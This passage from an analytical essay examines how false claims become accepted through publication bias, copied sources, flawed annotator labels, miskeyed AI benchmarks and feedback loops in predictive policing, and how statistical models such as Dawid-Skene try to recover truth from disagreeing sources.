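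*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but cited an article questioning the operation's effectiveness only twice. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traces claims about irrigation's share of food production and water use through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It follows each chain of citations to the last document and checks whether that document makes the claim and, if so, whether it gives a source.

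### When negative results stay unpublished

Greenberg's neglected papers at least reached print, but many negative results never do. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a mathematical model of what follows. In the model, scientists test a claim repeatedly, and each test comes out positive (supporting the claim) or negative. Readers update their belief with each published result until the community either accepts the claim as fact or rejects it. Nissen and colleagues call acceptance canonization, and they use "fact" for what a community accepts, whether or not it is true. The main parameters are these:

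| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | Chance that a test of a false claim is positive | 0.05 |
| *β* | Chance that a test of a true claim is negative | 0.4 |
| *ρ*<sub>0</sub> | Chance of publishing a negative result, if scientists publish every positive one | 0.1 |
| *q*<sub>0</sub> | Initial belief that the claim is true | 0.5 |
| *τ*<sub>0</sub>, *τ*<sub>1</sub> | Levels of belief at which the community rejects or accepts the claim | 0.001, 0.999 |

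Suppose that the claim is false and scientists test it a thousand times. About 50 tests come out positive by chance, and all of these appear in print. The other 950 are negative, and about 95 of these appear. The share of published tests that are positive is therefore:

$$\omega_F = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho_0} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.095} \approx 0.34$$

The readers in the model know the error rates *α* and *β*, but assume that every result gets published. They therefore treat a positive result as strong evidence, because it would be twelve times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false (0.6 against 0.05). They multiply their odds by 12 for each positive result and by about 0.42 for each negative one. Although only about one in three published results is positive, their odds in favour of the false claim roughly double with every three papers, since 12 × 0.42 × 0.42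 is about 2.1.

With these error rates and thresholds, Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim will probably become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Demanding more evidence doesn't help when publication is this selective, because each new paper on average makes the false claim seem more likely. True claims are nearly always accepted, so acceptance is still some evidence of truth, but weaker evidence than readers suppose.

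A value of 0.1 for *ρ*<sub>0</sub> is plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials as negative. They published another five negative trials as though the results were positive.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that readers make no allowance for missing results. A reader who knew that only a tenth of negative results were published would expect 94% of published tests to be positive if the claim were true, so she would take a literature with only 34% positive as strong evidence against the claim. Nissen and colleagues reply that readers usually can't estimate how much is missing. That is fair, but most scientists know that something is missing and can give positive results at least a little less weight.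 The example is therefore probably closer to a worst case than to ordinary practice.

Dishonest or careless analysis makes false claims more likely to be accepted. If researchers try several analyses and report only the one that gives a positive result, the actual false positive rate may be 25% when readers think it is 5%. Some false claims can then become accepted even if every negative result is published.

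### How established errors get corrected

Negative results may become easier to publish once a claim is famous, because contradicting a famous claim is newsworthy. Nissen and colleagues describe research on whether animals with more symmetrical bodies are more attractive or more successful at mating. The first papers all reported strong associations, but over time a growing share found none. In their model, false claims are much less likely to become accepted if the chance of publishing a negative result rises with belief in the claim. They also point out that a false claim will eventually conflict with other things scientists know, which may lead scientists to re-examine it.

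*Propagation of errors in citation networks* traces what happened to a paper on how cells die that appeared in *Nature* in December 2012. Several groups reported that they could not reproduce its findings, and it was retracted in February 2014. In September 2015, the last senior author's website still listed the paper without mentioning the retraction. Two later papers by other researchers suggested that the original findings were right, so a correction can also be mistaken.

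Other errors last much longer. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* mentions the belief that stress causes ulcers as a widespread error that scientists had come to agree on. In the muscle disease literature, a claim was still accepted after data critical of it had been in print for about 12 years.

Errors in Wikipedia can also last for years. The "Brazilian aardvark" stayed there from July 2008 until 2014, when a journalist traced its origin and somebody removed it. Kolbe's *An Accidental Wikipedia Hoax* describes how the journalist EJ Dickson found that a joke she had added to the article on Amelia Bedelia, a character in children's books, was still there more than five years later. By then, a professor in Taiwan and a book on Jews and Jesus had cited it. According to the blog Skeptophilia, a fictitious Scottish inventor of the electric toaster stayed in Wikipedia for ten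 years, and a museum and several news outlets repeated the story. SciTechDaily questioned the Eaton-Rosen name nine years after the anonymous edit, and Wikipedia's editors have since changed the article to say that people sometimes use the name "erroneously".

These cases can't show how long an error typically lasts, because nobody writes articles about hoaxes that editors delete within minutes, and the duration of a hoax that nobody has noticed can't yet be measured. *News and notes* (2014), in Wikipedia's newsletter The Signpost, mentions an earlier argument that hoaxes are few and that editors can catch them, but reports that the Amelia Bedelia story prompted readers to reveal several others. According to the magazine Input, it is practically impossible to know how common circular sourcing is.

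In the corrections whose cause is known, someone brought in information from outside the chain of repetition. Scientists repeated an experiment, a journalist looked for the origin of a name, and a hoaxer recognised her own joke. This outside information corresponds to the public signals that can break a cascade. Wikipedia makes such checks easier than most publications do because it keeps a dated record of every edit, so anyone can see whether a claim was there before the newspaper article that supposedly supports it.

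However, correcting the original does not correct the copies. Removing the name "Brazilian aardvark" from Wikipedia did not change the printed book that had already repeated it. Similarly, most of the retracted papers in Gracia's sample were still not marked as retracted in the training corpus.

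## How do annotators' labels become ground truth?

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites. According to *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, people in that field have used it since the 1960s, and one definition is information obtained by measuring at ground level instead of interpreting an image taken from a distance. If a satellite photograph seems to show wheat, a researcher can visit the field and check. Annotators who label sentences or photographs for an AI dataset usually can't make a similar check. Their labels are interpretations too, and the people who later treat them as ground truth rarely see how many annotators disagreed.

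### From five opinions to one label

Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a sentence from a sentiment dataset, "Had to remind him to toast the sandwich". Most annotators called it negative and a minority called it neutral. Liu and Roth don't give the vote count, so suppose five annotators split three to two.

Before annotators vote on a label, the makers of the dataset choose the categories, such as positive, negative and neutral. A review by a customer who was irritated by the service but enjoyed the sandwich fits none of these well, and the dataset has nowhere to record that. The makers then write the instructions. Annotators asked what the writer felt will imagine an annoyed customer, while those asked only what the words express can more easily defend "neutral". Once the makers pick one question, they never find out how people would have answered the other. Liu and Roth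 cite research in which the phrasing of the task and the choice of annotators affected how much people disagreed.

Each annotator reads the sentence, perhaps without the rest of the review, and clicks on a category. The click doesn't record how sure she was or why she chose that category. It may also record nothing about her, though an annotator's background and views can matter a good deal. In one study that Liu and Roth describe, conservative annotators were less likely than others to flag slurs against Black people and more likely to mark African American English as offensive.

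The makers now take the majority vote, and the sentence becomes "negative". If 60% of all possible annotators would choose "negative" and the rest "neutral", the chance that a panel of five has a negative majority is:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68$$

Nearly a third of such panels would have produced the opposite label. Some statistical methods weight annotators by their estimated reliability instead of counting every vote equally, but they can also produce a single label.

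Training on the merged label also rewards a model for being more certain than the annotators were. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.99, its cross-entropy loss is only 0.01 on the merged label but averages 1.85 over all five votes. The average loss over the votes is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.6.

In the released file, the sentence may look the same as one on which all five people agreed. Because human labelling is expensive, other researchers often reuse such labels, as some did with TruthfulQA's. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, in later benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), sometimes in many generated variants of the same problem. Translation can add errors too. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, notes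 that it can change which answer is correct. By then, the label may have passed through several datasets, and the person using it may have no way to ask the original annotators about it.

### How a wrong key turns a right answer into an error

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if that answer matches the answer key and none otherwise. If the right answer is 42 but the key contains 41, a model that answers 42 gets no point.

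Wrong keys can also change which model looks better. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the share of the other questions that a model gets right, and *m* the share of the wrong keys that it happens to match. Then:

$$\text{measured score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10% of a test's questions. One model gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 85.5%. Another gets only 90% of them right but gives the same wrong answer as the key on half of the miskeyed questions, so it scores 86% and ranks above the better model.

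This can only happen if the model and the key tend to make the same mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found evidence that they do. They studied ten popular datasets of images, text and audio, and used a trained classifier for each to flag items whose labels conflicted with its predictions. They then showed the flagged items (or a sample, for the two largest datasets) to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five workers reviewed each item, and a label was counted as wrong if fewer than three supported it.

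On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, which contains sketches. In ImageNet, which contains photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels. Northcutt and colleagues call their average a lower bound because nobody checked the items that the classifier had not flagged. But they admit that some corrections were mistaken even when all five workers agreed.

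Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models they tested. On the mislabelled items, however, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned the annotators' habits along with the subject. The researchers calculated that if the share of mislabelled ImageNet photographs rose by 6%, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, though people using the original labels would still choose ResNet-50.

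### The audits of 2026

Recent audits have found much higher error rates, partly because AI models now help with the checking and partly because the tests have become harder to write. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all these errors had made the stored answers wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on the first version. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the new version, while the ranking stayed similar.

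Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems. Reviewers understandably missed mistakes, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. These misses suggest that expert vetting alone is weak evidence that the answer key to a very hard test is right.

In coding benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automatic tests that check whether a model's change to some software works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken,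 and experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

Some of the tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so they rejected working code. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete work. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole set. Those solutions may have been good, but passing a broken task is poor evidence of that.

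Medical benchmarks have similar problems. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that five copies of an AI auditor checked 1,047 test labels in MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, and 279 were flagged as suspicious by at least four of the five. In some cases, the original labeling procedure had taken the wrong values from a patient's record or combined them incorrectly. In others, the question could not be answered.

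Land and Bikel found a way to look for bad keys without reading the questions. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions and modelled the probability that a model's answer matches the key:

$$P(\text{match}) = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. (This *a* is not the one in the earlier formula.) The function *σ* rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the chance of a match moves from *c* for very weak models to *d* for very strong ones. If the key is correct, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each question once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

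A judge based on GPT-5.4 rated the answer keys wrong for 95% of the 200 questions that looked worst by this measure. In one such question, the answer marked as better told travellers that Japanese women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. But the judge is also a strong model, so it may share the errors of the models whose answers were used to flag the questions.

One of the 114 models agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It had been trained on an unusually large mixture of public data of the same kind as the benchmarks. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have accidentally included the benchmark's labels, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either would give it a high value of *m* in the formula for the measured score.

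Audits of this type are weakest where the models and the answer key share a misconception. *Jais 3* examined only questions that at least one strong model got wrong, and acknowledges that this misses faults in questions that every model answers as the key does. The auditors also differ in strictness. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in a test set of human preferences between two answers. At least two of three AI models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

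### Mistakes, and questions with no single answer

Two annotators out of five who say that Sydney is the capital of Australia have made a mistake that anyone can correct with an atlas. But if two out of five call the sandwich sentence neutral, there may be nothing to correct. More time and better annotators should reduce the first kind of disagreement but could leave the second unchanged.

Counts of label errors often combine the two. Workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels, but only about half of these "errors" had an obviously better label. A majority agreed on a replacement for 1,428 of them. In another 597 cases, a majority saw both the labelled object and the one the classifier had suggested, and in 293 a majority saw neither. The remaining 598 had no majority for any answer.

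The share was smaller still in *From Small to Large* (2026), in which the model Claude Opus 5.5 audited a medical answer key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, rechecked every question that the model flagged. Of the 445 audited questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 stayed flagged after the second review. The reviewers classed four of the 60 keys as wrong and two as outdated. In 15 cases another answer was equally defensible, and the other 39 questions were ambiguous or flawed. Across the whole audit, 125 questions stayed flagged, and removing them raised every model's score by two to three percentage points. No clinician had yet reviewed the flags.

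Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that not every item has one true label, and that disagreement between annotators often carries information about the item. Later research, which Liu and Roth survey, gives several reasons to keep every annotator's label. Some disagreements about what a sentence implies reflect real ambiguity, and standard models trained to judge such implications are too confident about contested examples. Models trained on single labels also do badly on items that divided the annotators. A majority vote can also hide a consistent minority. If most annotators misread African American English as hostile, the released labels leave out the judgments of the minority who understand it correctly, and models learn to flag harmless posts by Black writers.

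The case for a single label is strongest when a question has a factually correct answer. If two annotators say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model can learn something about annotators from their labels, but nothing useful about Australia. A test also needs a definite answer key to rank models. Land and Bikel think that questions without one best answer may still be usable for training, where errors tend to average out. They consider such questions poor test items because the scoring treats each label as certain.

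*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) shows how careful adjudication can work. The task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. Models flagged labels that might be wrong, and independent experts decided under a rule fixed in advance. The experts changed 211 labels, and on these items the model GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost five. It can't have memorised the new labels, which did not exist during its training. But models had helped choose which labels the experts reviewed, so some of this gain was to be expected.

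These positions are compatible, since dataset makers can publish the votes next to the adjudicated label. Users could then tell, for each label, whether the experts had established a fact or only chosen one side of a disagreement.

### When the annotators are experts

Better-qualified annotators make fewer careless mistakes, but they can't supply facts that nobody has. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months at a large American hospital, watching managers in the radiology department decide whether to adopt five AI tools. Most of these managers were practising radiologists. They were drawn to the tools by their high reported accuracy, and then ran pilot studies with their own labels:

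| Tool | Reported score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outline | 0.79–0.91 | One of four experts, then a neuroradiologist's revision | One neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85–0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist |
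| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |

Most of the scores are the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. The brain tumour scores measure how closely the tool's outlines match the experts'.

All five tools did worse in the pilots than the managers had expected. One manager said the brain tumour tool "takes half the scalp with it." When the managers looked for explanations, they found that radiologists in the mammogram tool's study had worked without the patients' earlier images, so that people and software would have the same information. Ignoring those images in ordinary practice would be malpractice. The managers also began to doubt their own labels. One asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but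 is the radiologist right?" They had several standards for outlining a tumour, each giving a different result, and no outside check on a child's bone age.

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels captured the experts' answers but not how they cope with uncertainty, such as by comparing images over time. That seems right, but the pilots can't show how much of the disagreement came from the tools' errors. For mammograms, the developers had used biopsies as ground truth, while the hospital mostly relied on one radiologist's opinion, so the pilot could have counted correct answers from the tool as errors.

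The managers continued with three of the tools without having established that they were accurate. They wanted the chest tool to find urgent cases faster and could tolerate some false alarms. They considered their existing way of measuring brain tumours so poor that almost anything would improve on it. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less clear. Errors there could be more harmful, and better evidence takes months or years to collect.

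### When people act on a label

When people act on a label, they may produce new data that seem to confirm it. If a school labels a girl a weak reader and puts her in a group that gets fewer books, she may fall behind as a result, and the label becomes true. If the school instead gives extra reading tests only to the children it has labelled weak, it will record more failures by them, which will seem to confirm the label even if they read as well as everyone else.

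Predictive policing can produce the second result. Software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, the police patrol those places, and whatever they find goes into the records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Police recorded about 200 times as much drug crime in some mostly poor and non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere, though estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city. (The article describes these records as arrests, but HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that they are a version of the police department's crime reports.)

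Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from the company PredPol on these records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to the places already over-represented, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they fed these extra discoveries back in, the gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places and for the rest kept growing. The simulation did not change how much drug crime took place.

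Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why such a loop need not settle at the right answer. Imagine an urn with one ball for every crime recorded in area A or area B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area it names and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball for that area. Suppose patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B then has 52.4% of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols. But if it does, its share of newly recorded crime will be:

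$$\frac{0.524\times 0.11}{0.524\times 0.11+0.476\times 0.10}\approx 0.548$$

B's share of the balls therefore keeps rising, and so does its share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the shares settle at random values that depend on how many balls of each kind the urn held at the start, and the police never learn that the rates are equal.

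Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not the police are there. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports and discoveries have equal weight, B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols, which is a small error. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report a crime, but Lum and Isaac point out that willingness to report varies with trust in the police. Reporting also depends on the type of crime, since people report burglaries but few phone the police about their own drug use.

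Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from a field trial in Los Angeles. The trial relied on burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Officers received maps of likely crime locations, made by an algorithm on some days and by a human analyst on others, with the days chosen at random. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the marked areas on the algorithm's days, but more crime happened there too, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

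This is good evidence that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts during the trial, which lasted at most 239 days in any one police division. But the algorithm and the analysts could still have shared a bias. One of the researchers, Mohler, had also helped develop the algorithm. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for software that uses data on arrests, or on crimes that police have more discretion about pursuing.

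Lum and Isaac could question the Oakland records because the health survey did not depend on where the police went. An independent reading test would not show whether the label held back the girl in the slow reading group. If she has fallen behind, an outside examiner will find that she reads badly, which matches the label. To find out whether the label was the cause, the school would have to know how similar children read without it, for example by assigning some of them to reading groups at random.

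## Can truth be recovered from what people say?

Unlike the school, a learner with only a corpus can't run an experiment. It has to judge the claims in the corpus by comparing them with one another, and a sceptic can argue that this is impossible.

### Two worlds that produce the same text

Take the invented hundred pages about knuckle cracking, ninety of which claim that it causes arthritis. In one possible world, *w*<sub>1</sub>, the claim is true and most of the writers learned it from doctors. In another, *w*<sub>2</sub>, cracking is harmless and most of the writers repeated an old magazine column. If the text *T* is equally likely in both worlds, Bayes' rule gives:

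$$\frac{P(w_1\mid T)}{P(w_2\mid T)}=\frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}\times\frac{P(T\mid w_1)}{P(T\mid w_2)}=\frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)}$$

The learner should therefore keep the same odds it gave the two worlds before reading anything. A better algorithm would not help, because it would receive the same input in both worlds and give the same answer. More text would not help either if it would be the same in both worlds.

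The argument is valid, but it applies only to worlds that would produce the same text. If doctors in both worlds examined thousands of knuckle crackers and published what they found, the two corpora would probably differ. To say which worlds a learner can tell apart, we need a model of how people come to make claims.

### Grading sources without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with a small version of this problem in medical records. Clinicians may record different answers for the same patient, and nobody has the true answer to compare them with. Dawid and Skene estimated the true answers and the clinicians' error rates together. Treating the most senior clinician as always right would have counted each of her mistakes as an error by everyone who disagreed with her.

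In their model, every question has a hidden true answer, and each source has its own error rates. The model also assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and that each source is as accurate on true claims as on false ones. Let *π* be the share of claims that are true and *a<sub>i</sub>* the chance that source *i* is right, and let *x<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if that source affirms a claim and 0 if it denies it. The probability of a particular pattern of answers is then:

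$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\pi\prod_i a_i^{x_i}(1-a_i)^{1-x_i}+(1-\pi)\prod_i (1-a_i)^{x_i}a_i^{1-x_i}$$

To fit the model, a program can start by guessing that the majority is right about each claim. It counts how often each source agrees with these guesses, gives more weight to the sources that agree more often, and revises the guesses. It repeats these steps until the guesses stop changing.

It may seem odd that anyone can grade sources without knowing a single correct answer. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, give a formula that makes it easier to see how. Suppose sources A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Double each rate and subtract one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Define a source's reliability as *θ* = 2*a* − 1, so that it is 0 for someone who flips coins and 1 for someone who is always right. If the sources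 err independently, each of the three numbers is the product of two reliabilities, and so:

$$\theta_A^2=\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

A's reliability is therefore 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Two sources would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 74% also fits one source being always right and the other being right 74% of the time.

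However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, so the agreement rates fit equally well if A is right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The full model has the same problem, because replacing *π* with 1 − *π* and every *a<sub>i</sub>* with 1 − *a<sub>i</sub>* swaps the two halves of the formula without changing their sum. For example, if 70% of claims are true, the chance that A, B and C all affirm a claim is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 35%. If 30% of claims are true and the sources are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the sum contains the same two terms in the other order. These are two worlds of the kind the sceptic described, and we can't distinguish them however many reports we collect.

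A statistical model is identifiable if different settings always predict different data. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that nobody understood when the 1979 model was identifiable until later researchers found conditions. Bonald and Combes require at least three informative sources and a positive average reliability. The second condition rules out the flipped solution, but the reports alone can't show whether it holds. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) describes a program that starts near a solution in which most reports are correct, and acknowledges that this starting point encodes a belief about annotators.

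The belief is often reasonable. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites evidence that paid annotators at worst answer randomly, which would put their reliability at zero or above. But the paper also says that a source's accuracy is likely to vary with the difficulty of the question. The ninety people who wrote about knuckles could be right about most things and still do worse than chance on the knuckle question.

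Another option is to choose a definition of truth that rules the problem out. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) mentions a definition of ground truth under which workers are automatically right more often than wrong on average. If "true" meant whatever most of the crowd would answer, the flip could not arise, but a popular myth would count as true.

### Where trust in testimony comes from

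Philosophers disagreed about the source of this outside assumption long before anyone wrote the formula. David Hume argued in 1748 that we believe witnesses because experience has shown us that their reports usually match the facts. Someone who hears that it is raining can look out of the window, and after enough such checks they have reason to trust the next report. A learner with only a corpus cannot make these checks. Even people can check very little of what they hear, and much of what they believe about other people's reliability also came from other people.

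Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they are told. A child who demanded evidence before trusting anyone would never learn enough to evaluate the evidence. Reid's view supplies the assumption needed to recover truth from what people say, which is that they tend to tell the truth, but these tendencies don't by themselves show that trust is justified.

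Reid's child also suggests why the complete flip is less worrying than it looks. If everyone said "it's raining" on dry days and "it's dry" on wet ones, a child would grow up thinking that "raining" means dry, and she would be right about how her community used the word. People who affirmed every falsehood and denied every truth would in effect be using "yes" to mean "no". A more realistic worry is that people are right about the weather and wrong about joints, which we can't explain by saying they use words differently.

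### What agreement is worth

Suppose now that we know the sources beat chance. An independent source that is right 60% of the time affirms a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.4, so its support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. If the claim started at even odds and ten such sources affirm it, the odds become 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to one. If nine of the ten copied the tenth, they add nothing, and the odds are only 1.5 to one.

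More accurate sources should get more weight. Bonald and Combes prove that the best way to combine independent answers is a weighted vote in which a source that is right with probability *a* has a weight equal to the natural logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*). A source that is right 90% of the time therefore outvotes five that are right 60% of the time, but not six.

If the hundred writers on knuckles were all independent and right 60% of the time, their ninety-to-ten split would put the odds that the arthritis claim is true at 1.5<sup>80</sup> to one, or more than a hundred trillion to one. If the ninety all copied one column and the other ten wrote independently, there would be one independent source for the claim and ten against it. The odds would then be 38 to one that the claim is false, even though the reader would see the same hundred pages.

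She doesn't need to be sure that people copied for this to matter. Let *c* be the chance that all ten sources in the earlier example repeat a single original, and suppose that otherwise they are independent. When all ten affirm the claim, they multiply its odds by:

$$\frac{0.6\,c+0.6^{10}(1-c)}{0.4\,c+0.4^{10}(1-c)}$$

| Chance that all ten repeat one source | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
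| 0 | 58 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 13 to 1 |
| 1% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 1.5 to 1 |

A one per cent chance that the sources copied removes most of the value of their agreement as evidence. Ten independent sources of this quality would all affirm a true claim only 0.6% of the time, while ten copies always agree, so unanimity among mediocre sources is a sign that they copied.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about independent sources in 1785, in what people now call the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows. For 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, it is:

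$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

If everyone in a group copies one person who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, however large the group is. Cascades can cause this even when nobody is careless. Condorcet's jury theorem also works in reverse. If each of 101 people is independently right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a larger group does worse.

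These calculations all involve yes-or-no questions, which makes agreement look less informative than it often is. Suppose a question has 101 equally likely answers, perhaps because it asks for a number, and a source that is wrong picks one of the other 100 at random. Two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time could easily both be wrong, but they would rarely give the same wrong answer. If they agree, the odds that their answer is right are 225 to one, compared with 2.25 to one for a yes-or-no question.

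Recovering truth from what people say depends on their mistakes being unrelated. Independent people can reach the same wrong number if they share a coherent error, which is a set of false answers that all follow from one consistent rule. Researchers also vary whether errors are scattered or coherent when they train models on deliberately contradictory text.

### How the world limits what people write

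The sceptic's two worlds differ in one fact about knuckles but contain the same hundred pages. It's much harder to describe two such worlds that share an entire modern corpus, because people write partly in response to what happens to them. If an almanac gives the wrong date for an eclipse, readers can see the mistake when that date arrives. Engineers who use a wrong figure for the strength of steel eventually discover the error. Successful predictions, measurements and records made for other purposes all depend on the facts, so they limit which errors can last.

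Consequences correct some false beliefs far more than others. Someone who wrongly believes that knuckle cracking causes arthritis stops cracking her knuckles, and nothing happens to correct her. Some reports about knuckle cracking do still depend on what it does to joints. In 1998, the physician Donald Unger wrote that he had cracked the knuckles of only one hand for fifty years and had found no arthritis in either. One man's experience is weak evidence, but his letter would have been less likely if cracking did serious damage. A page that repeats a family warning would probably read the same whether or not it did. A learner that could tell these kinds of page apart would have good reason to weight them differently.

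Arithmetic is the easiest case. GPT-3's wrong answer for 1241 times 123 conflicts with other products that a learner can find or work out. A hundred times 1241 is 124,100 and 23 times 1241 is 28,543, which add up to 152,643. The product is also the same in every possible world, so the sceptic can't construct two worlds in which it differs. The learner only has to work out what the symbols mean and how to apply the rules. After that, it can prove the answer instead of counting how many pages give it, so even a thousand pages with the wrong product wouldn't change the result.

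A well-recorded event, such as the execution of Charles I on 30 January 1649, is different because it could have turned out otherwise. Fifty-nine commissioners signed his death warrant. Royalists mourned him, his opponents defended the execution, and the monarchy returned in 1660 and prosecuted many of those responsible. The records come from people with opposed interests, so it would be surprising if they had all agreed on the same falsehood.

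The date shows why a learner can't just count documents. The English then began the new year on 25 March, so the death warrant gives the year as 1648. Someone who didn't know this would date every English event between January and March a year too early, and these errors would be consistent with each other. A learner whose corpus explains the old calendar can correct them all at once.

The sceptic can still imagine a world in which a perfect double died on the scaffold and everyone wrote the same documents. No text could rule this out, so the learner has to reject it on the grounds that it was improbable to begin with. Hume similarly proposed that we should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false.

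Some historical claims remain contested because the surviving texts fit several versions of events about equally well. Edward V, aged twelve, and his younger brother disappeared in the Tower of London in 1483, after their uncle took the throne as Richard III. Many books say that Richard had them killed. The most famous account is by Thomas More, who was about five when they disappeared and wrote some thirty years later, under the dynasty that had overthrown Richard. Later chroniclers reused More's account, and Shakespeare drew on the chroniclers.

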